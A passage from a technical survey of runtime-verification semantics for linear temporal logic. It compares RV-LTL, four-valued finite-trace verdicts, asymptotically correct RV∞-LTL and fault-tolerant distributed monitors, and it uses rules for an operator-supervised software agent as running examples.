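| F false | any | false | presumably false |
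| G p ∨ ¬G p | p at every step | true | presumably true |

Nobody would write most of these formulas on purpose, but a fragment like F false can end up inside a larger rule. Stolz and Leucker use G(p → F false), a roundabout way of forbidding p. LTL3, and so RV-LTL, returns false as soon as p occurs. FLTL4 returns "presumably false" from then on, unless its simplifier recognises F false as false. If the rule is written as G ¬p, FLTL4 also returns false at once. Its verdict can therefore depend on how a rule is written even where RV-LTL's does not. Anyone who wants an alarm to fire only on a conclusive "false" has good reason to accept the overhead of RV-LTL's automata, or at least to keep the formulas simple.

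For X true, the right verdict depends on whether the run can end. Suppose the operator requires the agent to take at least one more step after every deletion, so that it has time to write a log entry: G(d → X true). No infinite trace can violate this rule, so RV-LTL returns a final verdict of "true" after the first state. If the operator then kills the agent straight after a deletion, the agent has broken the rule, but the monitor has already returned "true". FLTL4 returns "presumably false" after the deletion and would change that verdict if another step followed. Bauer and colleagues justify anticipation by saying that in runtime verification there will clearly be a next state, even though it is not yet known, but this is not clear for an agent that someone can stop at any moment.

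## 2009 to 2022: four verdicts for runs that really end

RV-LTL reaches its conclusive verdicts as if the run never ends, and its presumptive verdicts as if the run has just ended. These assumptions conflict, so RV-LTL returns a final "true" on G(d → X true) even though the operator can still kill the agent straight after a deletion.

Two groups of researchers avoided the conflict by accepting a finite run as complete. The middle verdicts then need no "presumably", because they record whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now, which is a fact about the trace.

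### Currently true and currently false

*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) extends a 2009 workshop paper, *Runtime Verification of Safety-Progress Properties*. Its opening example is the rule G p ∨ F q. Let p mean that the agent is idle, as before, and let q mean here that a reviewer signs off the session. If the run stops after two idle steps, the rule holds. If it stops after an idle step and then an active one, with no sign-off, the rule does not hold. LTL3 returns "?" in both cases. Falcone et al. call this undesirable and want "currently true" for the first trace and "currently false" for the second.

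RV-LTL also separates these two traces, and the authors describe their verdicts as similar to it. They differ in what they take a rule to be. Bauer and colleagues evaluate one formula in two logics. For Falcone and colleagues, a rule is a pair of sets: the finite traces that are acceptable as complete runs, and the infinite traces that are acceptable. The verdict after a prefix u is

- true, if u and all its continuations, finite and infinite, are acceptable;
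- false, if neither u nor any continuation is acceptable;
- currently true, if u is acceptable but some continuation is not;
- currently false, if u is not acceptable but some continuation is.

An engineer only has to describe a set ψ of finite traces and choose one of four patterns for extending ψ to infinite traces, rather than write out both sets.

| Pattern | An infinite trace is acceptable if | ψ for the agent | Resulting rule |
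|---|---|---|---|
| always | every prefix is in ψ | no deletion without consent so far | G(d → c) |
| at least once | some prefix is in ψ | the last step has a report | F a |
| regularly | infinitely many prefixes are in ψ | no task is open | G(r → F a) |
| persistently | all but finitely many prefixes are in ψ | the agent is idle at the last step | F G p |

The pattern also determines which finite traces are acceptable. Under "regularly", for example, a finite trace is acceptable if it is in ψ and has arbitrarily long continuations in ψ. For the response rule, the acceptable traces are those with no open task.

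One deterministic Streett automaton can represent both sets. In the simplest case, it has some states marked R and some marked P. A finite trace is acceptable if it ends in a marked state. An infinite trace is acceptable if it visits R-states infinitely often or eventually stays among P-states. The response rule needs two states, "no open task" (marked R) and "open task" (unmarked). To find the verdict, the monitor checks whether the current state is marked and whether the run can still reach a state of the other kind. Each state can lead to the other, so the verdict is "currently true" when no task is open and "currently false" when one is.

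Falcone and colleagues also changed the definition of a monitorable rule. The older definition, by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, requires that after every prefix some finite continuation would settle the rule. The response rule fails this test. Oddly, it passes with an added ban on a second task arriving while the first is open, because two tasks in a row would then settle the rule. Falcone and colleagues instead call a rule monitorable with a given verdict domain if no acceptable finite trace ever gets the same verdict as an unacceptable one. With the three verdicts of LTL3, only "always" and "at least once" rules qualify. With the four verdicts, every rule qualifies by construction, since the verdicts already show whether the finite trace is acceptable. The negative result for three verdicts is the useful part. G p ∨ F q is monitorable by the older definition, yet an LTL3 monitor cannot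 separate the two traces above.

The same four verdicts can control an enforcement monitor, which edits the run as well as checking it. The monitor stores the latest event on "currently false", releases all stored events on "currently true", halts the program on "false", and switches itself off on "true". For the response rule, it would release the first three steps of the late run and the first six steps of the regular run. Both runs end with the verdict "currently false", but the amount held back differs. The monitor can only hold back events it controls, which might include the agent's outgoing messages but not tasks that have already arrived.

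### Temporary and permanent verdicts

In business process management, runs normally end. A booking or an insurance claim is a "case" that someone opens and eventually closes. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2022) stress that the length of a case is finite but has no upper limit. A monitor must therefore still account for infinitely many possible continuations, all finite.

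Maggi, Montali and colleagues brought RV-LTL into this field in 2011 with *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*. They kept its four cases but allowed only finite continuations, and chose not to discuss the "subtle differences" that result. Their example is an invented set of rules for an investor. Under one rule, an investor who receives money must buy bonds or stocks before receiving any more. Another rule forbids bonds and a high yield in the same case. The investor receives money, buys bonds, gets a high yield and receives money again. The high yield permanently violates the second rule. The last payment makes the first rule "possibly violated", because an investment is due. When the case closes, the monitor receives a special "complete" event, and the violation of the first rule becomes permanent.

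Maggi and colleagues merged the two positive verdicts and showed users only three states, because they found that business rules are rarely satisfied permanently. As a result, users cannot see when a rule is permanently satisfied and its monitor can be switched off.

De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in the preprint of the 2022 article, restored the fourth verdict and gave exact definitions. Let u be the prefix and let w range over all finite continuations. A rule φ is

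- permanently satisfied, if uw satisfies φ for every w;
- temporarily satisfied, if u satisfies φ but uw violates it for some w;
- temporarily violated, if u violates φ but uw satisfies it for some w;
- permanently violated, if uw violates φ for every w.

Here "satisfies" is meant in the sense of FLTL, which this literature calls LTLf. The continuation w can be empty, so a permanent verdict also holds if the run stops now. *Monitoring Business Metaconstraints* (Montali, 2014) explains temporary satisfaction as "OK now, could become BAD in the future".

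All four verdicts come from one deterministic automaton, which accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy φ. The verdict depends on whether the current state is accepting and whether the run can still reach a state of the other kind, which is the same test used for the simplest Streett automata. The paper's example, adapted to the agent, is X(d → X̄ l), where l means that the agent writes a log entry. If the agent deletes something at the second step, it must write a log entry at the third, if there is one.

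| Trace so far | Current state | States still reachable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steps, or one | not accepting | both kinds | temporarily violated |
| two steps, with a deletion at the second | accepting | both kinds | temporarily satisfied |
| two or more steps, with no deletion at the second | accepting | accepting only | permanently satisfied |
| three or more, with a deletion at the second and a log entry at the third | accepting | accepting only | permanently satisfied |
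| three or more, with a deletion at the second and no log entry at the third | not accepting | not accepting only | permanently violated |

The automaton has to be deterministic, because a nondeterministic one can be in both an accepting and a non-accepting state after the same prefix, and the test would then give conflicting results. The preprint's marking rule for temporary violations contains a misprint. It requires that no accepting state be reachable and, in the next condition, that one be reachable. The worked example uses the correct condition.

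This is simpler than RV-LTL's two-machine monitor. It isn't necessarily small, because building the automaton and making it deterministic can each cost an exponential.

Closing the case also settles verdicts that RV-LTL awkwardly leaves presumptive. Once the run is over, De Giacomo and colleagues count a temporarily satisfied rule as satisfied and a temporarily violated one as violated. An agent that exits without an unauthorised deletion gets "satisfied", where RV-LTL would leave it at "presumably true". This requires something to signal the end of the run to the monitor, whether the agent exits normally or is killed. The late and regular runs still get the same verdict, "temporarily violated", on the response rule after step 7. If the operator kills the agent at that point, both runs count as violations.

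### Where the domains disagree

The finite and infinite readings give opposite final verdicts on G X true, the rule that there is always a next step. Every infinite trace satisfies it, but no finite trace with at least one step does, because the last step has no successor. RV-LTL therefore returns "true" after the first state, while over finite continuations the rule is permanently violated. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) use an equivalent formula in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* to show that the laws of temporal logic depend on whether traces are finite or infinite.

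The second verdict violates both impartiality and anticipation if the two maxims refer to infinite continuations, as Bauer and colleagues intended, because it is a final "false" on a rule that every infinite continuation satisfies. If the maxims refer to finite continuations instead, the temporary and permanent verdicts satisfy them and RV-LTL does not. One must therefore decide how runs end before using the maxims to choose between the domains.

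The next table compares the domains on several rules after at least one step. In the column that allows both kinds of continuation, the acceptable finite traces are those that satisfy the formula under FLTL.

| Rule and prefix | RV-LTL: infinite continuations | Falcone and colleagues: both kinds | De Giacomo and colleagues: finite continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| G X true, any prefix | true | currently false | permanently violated |
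| F ¬X true ("the run ends"), any prefix | false | currently true | permanently satisfied |
| G(d → X true), just after a deletion | true | currently false | temporarily violated |
| G F p ∧ G F ¬p, any prefix | presumably false | currently false | permanently violated |
| Response rule, a task open | presumably false | currently false | temporarily violated |
| Consent rule, after a breach | false | false | permanently violated |

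In the third row, the two newer domains are better suited to an agent that someone may stop. Both reflect that the rule is broken if the run stops now and repaired if another step follows.

The rule in the fourth row, G F p ∧ G F ¬p, is harder to judge. It requires the agent to keep returning to both idleness and work. On an infinite trace an agent can do this by alternating forever, so LTL3 returns "?" after every prefix. Under FLTL, G F p requires only that p hold at the last step, because no later step can satisfy F p there. G F ¬p requires ¬p at the same step. No finite trace with at least one step satisfies both, so RV-LTL always returns "presumably false", and over finite continuations the rule is permanently violated from the first state.

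That final verdict is correct for finite traces, but a monitor that stops the agent on a permanent violation would stop it at step 1, even if the agent was going to alternate as the operator wanted. The formula is at fault. An operator who expects the run to end has to decide whether it may end idle or at work. G(¬p → F p) requires every period of work to lead back to idleness, so under this formula the run must end idle.

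This example also shows an error in the automaton method of Falcone and colleagues. The rule needs a Streett automaton with two pairs of markings, one for each half of the rule, and the method accepts a finite trace only if it ends in a state marked in both pairs. No state is both idle and active, so no reachable state is acceptable and the automaton gives the verdict "false". Their definition gives "currently false", because an infinite continuation can satisfy the rule. The paper states that the two methods always agree, which is true for automata with a single pair.

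For rules without a next operator, RV-LTL and the finite domain always agree on the side of the verdict, true or false, but the finite-domain verdict can be final where the RV-LTL verdict is only presumptive. FLTL evaluates such a rule as if the last state repeated forever, so every finite continuation gets the same result as some infinite one. If all infinite continuations lead to the same result, all finite ones do too, so any conclusive RV-LTL verdict is also final over finite continuations. The converse fails for rules such as G F p ∧ G F ¬p, which is false on every finite run and true only if p keeps changing forever. For the operator's two rules, the verdicts match on every prefix.

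A rule can also change meaning without any clash between verdicts. Artale and colleagues give the example of a rule that every reviewer reaches a moment after which all the submissions they review will eventually be evaluated. On finite traces, this requires only that the submissions are evaluated at the last moment of the trace. In general, F G φ on a finite trace means "φ holds at the end".

The paper also covers insensitivity to infiniteness, a property that comes from work on planning. To test a rule for it, one pads a finite trace with infinitely many states in which an "end" marker holds and every other proposition is false, then checks whether the rule still holds. The response rule passes because the padding contains no new tasks, and the consent rule passes because it contains no deletions. G p fails because even if p ("the agent is idle") holds at every step of the finite trace,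 it is false throughout the padding. When checking finished runs with a tool built for infinite traces, G p therefore has to be written as G(p ∨ end).

### Rules about the verdicts on other rules

Once a rule is permanently violated, an ordinary monitor has nothing more to report on it, although the agent or the customer may still have to put things right. De Giacomo and colleagues handle this with metaconstraints, which are rules about the verdict on another rule. They write them in LDLf, a logic that combines LTL on finite traces with regular expressions. For any rule, the prefixes that receive a given verdict form a regular language, and LDLf can describe every regular language. A statement such as "φ is permanently violated" can therefore be written as an LDLf formula, which a monitor can check with the same kind of automaton.

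Their example is a small ticket-booking process. Under one rule, a customer who pays must later get a ticket. Another rule forbids a ticket and a cancellation in the same case. Under the metaconstraint, if the second rule is permanently violated, the customer must afterwards return the ticket. The customer pays, accepts the terms, cancels, collects the ticket anyway and then returns it.

| Event | Payment leads to ticket | Not both ticket and cancellation | Both rules together | Return after violation |
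|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| pay | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied |
| accept terms | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied |
| cancel | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied |
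| get ticket | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated | permanently violated | temporarily violated |
| return ticket | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated | permanently violated | permanently satisfied |

After the cancellation, each rule could still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation satisfies both. A monitor that only combined the two separate verdicts would report a temporary violation and miss the conflict. The method therefore uses one automaton per rule and another for the conjunction of all the rules. A further metaconstraint can specify which rule takes priority in a conflict.

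The rule in the last column includes a regular expression that makes the duty to return the ticket start at the point of violation. A simpler formula, "if the second rule is permanently violated, the customer returns the ticket", would also accept a return recorded before the violation. The operator could similarly require the agent to notify the user after any deletion without consent.

The booking process and the investor's rules are illustrations, not records of real cases. De Giacomo and colleagues built monitors for a real medical model and measured the time and space that construction took. Those measurements help show whether the method is practical, but not whether the people who run such processes make better decisions with four verdicts than with two.

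## 2012: verdicts that are right in the long run

Falcone, De Giacomo and their colleagues gave the middle verdicts an exact meaning by treating a finite run as complete. In *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL* (2012), Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider instead kept the assumption that the run goes on forever and looked at the whole sequence of verdicts a monitor returns along it. Any single presumptive verdict may turn out wrong, but they wanted the sequence to show in the long run whether the infinite run satisfies the rule. RV-LTL, which takes its presumptive verdicts from FLTL, can fail this test both on runs that satisfy the rule and on runs that violate it.

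### Wrong at every step

Suppose the agent can follow either of two plans, where p1 holds at each step at which it follows the first and p2 at each step at which it follows the second. The operator doesn't mind which plan the agent uses but wants it to settle on one, which is written FG p1 ∨ FG p2. But the agent switches at every step, so the trace is p1, p2, p1, p2 and so on.

After any prefix, the agent could still settle or keep switching, so LTL3 returns "?". Under FLTL, FG p1 means only that p1 holds at the last step, and FG p2 means only that p2 holds there. One of the two always holds at the last step, so FLTL returns true and RV-LTL returns "presumably true" at every step, even though the infinite run violates the rule.

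The paper also gives a worse variant, FG p ∨ FG ¬p, which says that the agent eventually stays idle forever or stays busy forever. Every state contains p or lacks it, so RV-LTL returns "presumably true" after every prefix of every run, and the operator learns nothing from the monitor. According to the paper, the fault lies in how FLTL treats "or". FLTL checks whether either half holds now but keeps no record of which half held a step ago.

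The opposite error needs two response rules. Let two users send the agent tasks, with r1 and a1 for the first user's tasks and reports, and r2 and a2 for the second user's. The rule is G(r1 → F a1) ∧ G(r2 → F a2). At odd steps the first user sends a task and the second gets a report, and at even steps they swap:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | r1, a2 | r2, a1 | r1, a2 | r2, a1 |
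| Whose task is open | first user's | second user's | first user's | second user's |
| First response rule, RV-LTL | presumably false | presumably true | presumably false | presumably true |
| Second response rule, RV-LTL | presumably true | presumably false | presumably true | presumably false |
| Both rules together, RV-LTL | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false |

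Every task gets its report one step later, so the infinite run satisfies the rule. But at every step one task is still open, so FLTL rejects the conjunction each time.

This is common for a busy agent. If new work always arrives before the old work is finished, a monitor for the combined rule keeps returning "presumably false", no matter how promptly the agent reports. It would return the same verdict if the agent had stopped answering the first user. An alarm tied to this verdict would never clear, and an enforcement monitor that releases the agent's messages only when no task is open would never release any. Monitoring the two rules separately avoids the problem in this case, because each rule's verdict returns to "presumably true" at every second step.

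The verdict is correct for a run that really ends, because whenever the operator stops this agent, one user is left without a report. The objection depends on judging the agent by what it would do if nobody stopped it.

### "Always" over a strong next

The third complaint concerns FLTL's two next operators. G X a requires a report at every step from the second onwards, so an infinite run in which the agent reports at every step satisfies it. FLTL nevertheless rejects the formula after every prefix of that run, as it does G X true. The weak next causes the reverse error under "eventually". FLTL accepts F X̄ a on every trace, even if no report ever comes.

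Amjad and colleagues write that the only presumptive verdict RV-LTL can give a safety rule is "presumably true". The safety rule G X a is an exception, so their statement needs a condition on next operators.

Morgenstern and colleagues return to a single next operator and read it as weak or strong depending on the operators around it. It is weak inside "always" and other operators that hold until something violates them, and strong inside "eventually" and the strong until, which need something to happen. The two engineers who wrote G(s → ¬X d) and G(s → X ¬d) for the same rule about withdrawn consent now get the same verdict, because next is weak in both formulas. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, choose between weak and strong next in the same way when they translate rules about infinite traces into rules about finite ones.

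### A verdict set for each class of rule

The new semantics, RV∞-LTL, keeps the conclusive verdicts of LTL3 and replaces only the part that RV-LTL takes from FLTL. The replacement depends on the rule's class in the safety-progress hierarchy, Manna and Pnueli's classification of temporal rules. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic classes in terms of prefixes. The first four rows below are the four patterns of Falcone and colleagues, where a prefix is acceptable if it belongs to a chosen set of finite traces.

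| Class | The infinite run satisfies the rule if | Example | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | every prefix is acceptable | G(d → c) | true, ⊤G, false |
| Guarantee (co-safety) | some prefix is acceptable | F a | true, ⊥F, false |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are acceptable | FG p | true, ⊤FG, ⊥FG, false |
| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are acceptable | G(r → F a) | true, ⊤GF, ⊥GF, false |
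| Streett, one clause | it satisfies a persistence rule or a recurrence rule | GF r → GF a | true, ⊤FG, ⊤GF, ⊥, false |
| Streett, k clauses | it satisfies all k clauses | k such rules joined by "and" | k verdicts, each from the row above |

The ⊤ symbols are presumptive verdicts of "true", and the ⊥ symbols are presumptive verdicts of "false". Below, a positive verdict is "true" or any ⊤ verdict, and a negative verdict is "false" or any ⊥ verdict.

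The obligation rules fall between the guarantee and persistence rows and combine safety and guarantee rules with "and", "or" and "not". The sandbox rule (p ∨ q) U r ∨ G p is an example. Amjad and colleagues prove that no prefix is ugly for any obligation rule, so a conclusive verdict always remains possible. Morgenstern and colleagues see no need to change RV-LTL's verdicts for this class.

The subscripts affect how to read the verdicts. If a run satisfies a persistence rule, negative verdicts must eventually stop, but with a recurrence rule they may continue forever as long as positive ones do too. The negation of a persistence rule is a recurrence rule, and vice versa, so ⊤FG for a rule corresponds to ⊥GF for its negation.

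A rule can belong to several classes, since every safety rule is also a persistence rule and a recurrence rule. *A New Approach to Stateless Model Checking of LTL Properties*, a 2016 paper that applies the semantics to program checking, advises using the smallest class that fits, because that gives the most informative results.

### The breakpoint

The main repair is a new rule for "or" between persistence rules. The disjunction φ ∨ ψ gets ⊤FG if φ has had a positive verdict at every step since the disjunction's last negative verdict, or if ψ has. Otherwise it gets ⊥FG. The step of that last negative verdict is called a breakpoint. The empty trace counts as negative, so there is always a breakpoint.

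For the agent that keeps switching plans, the verdict on FG p1 alone is positive exactly when p1 holds at the last step, and the verdict on FG p2 alone is positive exactly when p2 does.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | p1 | p2 | p1 | p2 |
| FG p1 | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| FG p2 | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| FG p1 ∨ FG p2, RV-LTL | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true |
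| FG p1 ∨ FG p2, with breakpoints | ⊤FG | ⊥FG | ⊤FG | ⊥FG |

At step 1, FG p1 has been positive since the start, so the disjunction is positive. At step 2, FG p1 is negative, and FG p2 was negative at step 1. Neither has been positive at every step, so the verdict is negative and step 2 becomes the new breakpoint. Step 3 is the only step since that breakpoint, and FG p1 is positive there, so the disjunction is positive again. At step 4 it is negative again. Negative verdicts keep recurring, which is correct for a run that violates the rule. They would stop if the agent settled on the first plan.

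The monitor needs only a little more memory for this "or", to record for each half whether it has been positive at every step since the breakpoint. The until operators need the same treatment because they also unfold into disjunctions.

To evaluate a recurrence rule, the monitor negates it, evaluates the negation as a persistence rule and swaps positive and negative verdicts. As a result, a conjunction of two recurrence rules is positive when each rule has been positive at least once since the conjunction's last positive verdict, even if at different steps. For the two users, the second response rule is positive at step 1 and the first at step 2, so the conjunction gets ⊥GF, then ⊤GF, and keeps alternating. If the agent stopped answering the first user, the conjunction could get at most one more positive verdict. The verdicts therefore distinguish a busy agent from one that neglects a user,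 but only over time.

### What the theorems guarantee

Morgenstern and colleagues call a semantics asymptotically correct if its verdicts converge to the truth about the infinite run. They prove the following:

- An infinite run satisfies a persistence rule if and only if finitely many of its prefixes get a negative verdict.
- An infinite run satisfies a recurrence rule if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes get a positive verdict.

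A run that violates a persistence rule gets infinitely many negative verdicts, and a run that violates a recurrence rule gets only finitely many positive ones.

The proof of the first theorem is by induction on the length of the formula, and the case of disjunction uses the breakpoint. Suppose first that the run satisfies φ ∨ ψ because it satisfies φ. By induction, φ is positive at every step after some step t. If the disjunction gets a negative verdict after t, that step is a breakpoint, and φ is positive at every step from then on, so the disjunction can never be negative again. The disjunction therefore gets at most one negative verdict after t, and only finitely many in total.

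Now suppose that the disjunction gets only finitely many negative verdicts. If φ and ψ each had a negative verdict after the last of these, then at the later of the two, neither formula would have held throughout since the breakpoint. The disjunction would then be negative again, which is a contradiction. So φ or ψ is positive from some step on, and by induction the run satisfies that formula. This half of the proof fails for RV-LTL, where φ and ψ can alternate in being positive, so that the disjunction stays positive although neither formula does.

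No monitor, even with more memory or more verdicts, can improve on the recurrence guarantee for the response rule, although that guarantee looks weak beside the other one. Suppose a monitor gave finitely many negative verdicts on every run that satisfies the response rule and infinitely many on every run that violates it. If the agent receives a task and withholds the report, the monitor must eventually give a negative verdict, because withholding the report forever would violate the rule. The agent can then deliver the report, receive a new task, and withhold the new report until the next negative verdict. Repeating this produces a run in which every task gets its report but the monitor gives infinitely many negative verdicts, which contradicts the assumption.

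Later work applies the same two criteria more widely. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) lets a monitor return numbers as well as truth values and judges it by the limit superior or limit inferior of its verdicts. When the only verdicts are true and false, the limit superior is true if infinitely many verdicts are true, and the limit inferior is true if only finitely many are false. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) requires the processes of a distributed monitor to report "no" only finitely often on correct behaviour and infinitely often on incorrect behaviour. It shows that some rules about shared counters, whose readings need only become correct eventually, can be checked in this sense but not in the usual, stricter one.

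### The price

Many rules are neither persistence nor recurrence rules. One example is "if tasks keep arriving forever, reports keep coming forever", written GF r → GF a or, equivalently, FG ¬r ∨ GF a. This is a Streett clause, which joins a persistence rule and a recurrence rule with "or". It has five possible verdicts because the monitor must report which kind of success it has observed.

Suppose the agent reports at odd steps and a new task arrives at even steps. At step 1 no task arrives, so the persistence half is positive and the monitor returns ⊤FG. The report at that step is a success for the recurrence half, but the verdict does not show it. At step 2 a task arrives, so the persistence half fails and the monitor returns ⊤GF to record the earlier success. Without this delayed record, the verdicts would alternate between ⊤FG and ⊥, and the run would look like a violation. The clause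 holds if ⊤GF occurs infinitely often, or if from some step on every verdict is ⊤FG or "true".

The monitor must also register each success only once, or a single report could produce positive verdicts forever. Weinhuber and colleagues face the same problem in their translation, where one occurrence of a pattern can make infinitely many prefixes acceptable, so they count only the first prefix that completes that occurrence.

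With k clauses, the monitor returns k verdicts at once, each with five possible values, so three clauses allow up to 5³ = 125 combinations. The operator has to follow each clause separately, because reducing the tuple to its lowest entry would bring back the error with the two users, whose response rules are never positive at the same step. Negation is also awkward, because it can change the number of verdicts. A single Streett clause gets one verdict, but its negation gets two, since it is a recurrence rule and a persistence rule joined by "and", which takes two clauses. This differs greatly from the lattice that Bauer and colleagues required. Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that some rules with n clauses need at least 5ⁿ truth values, but leave the question open.

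They also do not have one semantics for all of LTL. The definitions apply only to formulas in the right form, so any other formula needs rewriting first. The authors consider this a small restriction, because nearly all formulas used in practice already have the form and every LTL formula has an equivalent that does. In 2012 the general conversion was mostly of theoretical interest. According to Weinhuber and colleagues, the original method could enlarge a formula beyond any fixed tower of exponentials, while a method from 2024 keeps the growth to a single exponential. The newer method makes the approach more usable, though an exponentially longer formula can still mean a very long tuple.

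The most serious limitation for the operator is that the theorems cover only infinite runs. A monitor that follows RV∞-LTL could be changed to return ⊥GF on the response rule for the first million steps, regardless of what happens, and it would still satisfy the theorem, because a million verdicts don't affect whether infinitely many are positive. The theorem therefore does not constrain the verdict at step 7, or at any other step where the operator might stop the agent. To give growing confidence in a prediction, as in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025), a monitor needs further assumptions about the system.

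The breakpoint rule changes little at a fixed stopping point. On both the late run and the regular run, its verdicts on the response rule are positive at exactly the steps where RV-LTL's are. Both runs therefore end on ⊥GF, the late run after one positive verdict and the regular run after two. If each run continued in the same way, the regular run would keep getting positive verdicts and the late run would get no more, but under the theorem the difference between two and one after seven steps has no meaning.

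The paper defines "until" in two ways and states that they are equivalent, but the first, read literally, reacts one step later than the second. The verdicts above use the second, which unfolds "until" step by step and fits the paper's account of the switching example. The first does not count a task as open at the step where it arrives, so under it the regular run ends on ⊤GF and the late run on ⊥GF. Alice wants these verdicts, but they come out this way only because the definition reacts late. If the regular run had stopped one step later with its task still open, it too would have ended on ⊥GF, a step before she expects the report.

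Measuring the delay separates the two runs more directly. Henzinger and Saraç give the example of a monitor that returns the longest response time so far, including the time an open request has already waited. If time is counted from the step in which a request arrives, this monitor would return 3 for the late run after step 7 and 2 for the regular run.

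## 2014 to 2022: more verdicts for many monitors and many objects

Every monitor so far has read each state in full. A large system may have several monitors in different places, each recording part of the state, and any of them can crash. For example, the operator's agent might receive tasks on one machine and send reports from another, with a monitor on each. The two monitors can return different verdicts at the same step, and the operator has to work out from both verdicts what one monitor with the full record would have returned.

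In *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014) asked how many different verdicts, which they call opinions, each monitor needs for this. The number depends on the rule, and four can be too few.

### Monitors that cannot wait

In their model, n monitors share a memory with one register per monitor. A monitor can write only to its own register, but it can read all the registers at once, which is called taking a snapshot. Each monitor writes what it has observed, alternates between snapshots and further writes for a fixed number of rounds, and then returns an opinion. Monitors run at different speeds, and any number of them may crash. A crashed monitor looks the same as a slow one, so the algorithm must be wait-free, meaning that no monitor ever waits for another.

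Wait-free monitors that only read and write shared memory cannot always agree on the system's state. In *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues conclude that differing verdicts are unavoidable. Fraigniaud and colleagues therefore require something weaker than agreement: a collection of opinions that can arise when the system is in order must never arise when it is not.

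Even this is impossible with two opinions, "yes" and "no", for a single task and its report. Let the system be in order if both have occurred or neither has. The second monitor has recorded the task and no report. Consider two cases for the first monitor:

- It has recorded nothing. The task is open, so the system is not in order.
- It has recorded both the task and the report, so the system is in order.

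If the first monitor runs alone, it must return "yes" in either case, because its own record is in order and the other monitor may have crashed. If the second runs alone, it must return "no". In all other executions, at least one monitor reads the other's record. After one round, the four possible final views form a chain: the first monitor with its own record, the second with both records, the first with both records, and the second with its own record. Any two neighbours in the chain can occur together in one execution. Since the chain starts with "yes" and ends with "no", some pair of neighbours must return different verdicts. Both cases can therefore produce one "yes" and one "no", although only one case is in order. Further rounds lengthen the chain but leave it connected, so the same result remains possible.

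### Two verdicts that cannot be reconciled

*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to temporal rules. At each step, every monitor samples the state, recording each proposition as true, false or unknown. The monitors exchange samples through the shared memory. Each then replaces any remaining unknowns with a default value, such as false, and evaluates the rule in RV-LTL.

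This fails for the response rule, which only ever gets presumptive verdicts, when the run has just begun and the first monitor finishes before the second writes anything.

| | A task has arrived | A task has arrived and the agent has reported |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor's view | nothing | the task |
| Its verdict | presumably true | presumably false |
| Second monitor's view | the task | the task and the report |
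| Its verdict | presumably false | presumably true |
| Verdict on the full state | presumably false | presumably true |

Both columns contain one "presumably true" and one "presumably false", but the verdict on the full state differs, so no method of combining the two presumptive verdicts can be right in both.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues use a longer formula that also forbids a report before the first task. A single report can settle this formula. With one kind of task, it causes no such clash, because a completed task gets the conclusive verdict "true", which breaks the tie. The clash returns when they join two such formulas, one for each of two kinds of task, because completing one kind leaves the combined formula undecided.

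### The family with 2k + 4 values

Their remedy is a family of logics, one for each k ≥ 0. The logic for k has the values true and false, plus ⊤0, …, ⊤k for "presumably true" and ⊥0, …, ⊥k for "presumably false". That makes 2k + 4 values, and k = 0 gives RV-LTL. The authors describe the index as a degree of certainty. It follows the completed-trace verdict:

- At the first state the index is 0.
- When the FLTL verdict changes from true to false, the index rises by one, unless it is already k.
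- Otherwise the index stays the same.

A monitor with a partial view considers the ways its knowledge of the latest state could have grown from nothing. It applies these rules to each and takes the highest index it can reach. In the table above, an empty view gives ⊤0. A view with only the task gives ⊥1, because the verdict has changed from true to false. A view with both the task and the report gives ⊤1.

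The first column now has the verdicts ⊤0 and ⊥1, and the second has ⊥1 and ⊤1. The combined verdict for each column is the highest value in the order ⊥0 < ⊤0 < ⊥1 < ⊤1 < …, without its index. This correctly gives "presumably false" for the first column and "presumably true" for the second. This order ranks verdicts by how much the monitor has read, whereas the order on RV-LTL's verdicts ranks them by how true they are. It works because snapshots are nested, so the monitor that takes the last one has everything the others have, and its verdict should prevail.

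Six values are enough here. For the two kinds of task, the authors use eight because finishing one task and receiving the other raises the index to 2.

### How many values a rule needs

The number of values a rule needs depends on its alternation number, which measures how often the verdict can switch as information accumulates. Fraigniaud and colleagues illustrate it with leader election, where every process must name the same participating process. If process 1 names process 2, which has not yet been heard from, the record is not in order. When process 2 then names itself, the record is in order, and when process 3 also names itself, the record is out of order again. No alternating sequence is longer than these three records, so the alternation number is 3.

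Three opinions are also necessary and sufficient for this rule. A monitor returns "red" if its view contains two different leaders, "orange" if the processes agree on a leader that has not yet appeared, and "green" if they agree on one that has. The election is in order if at least one monitor returns "green" and none returns "red".

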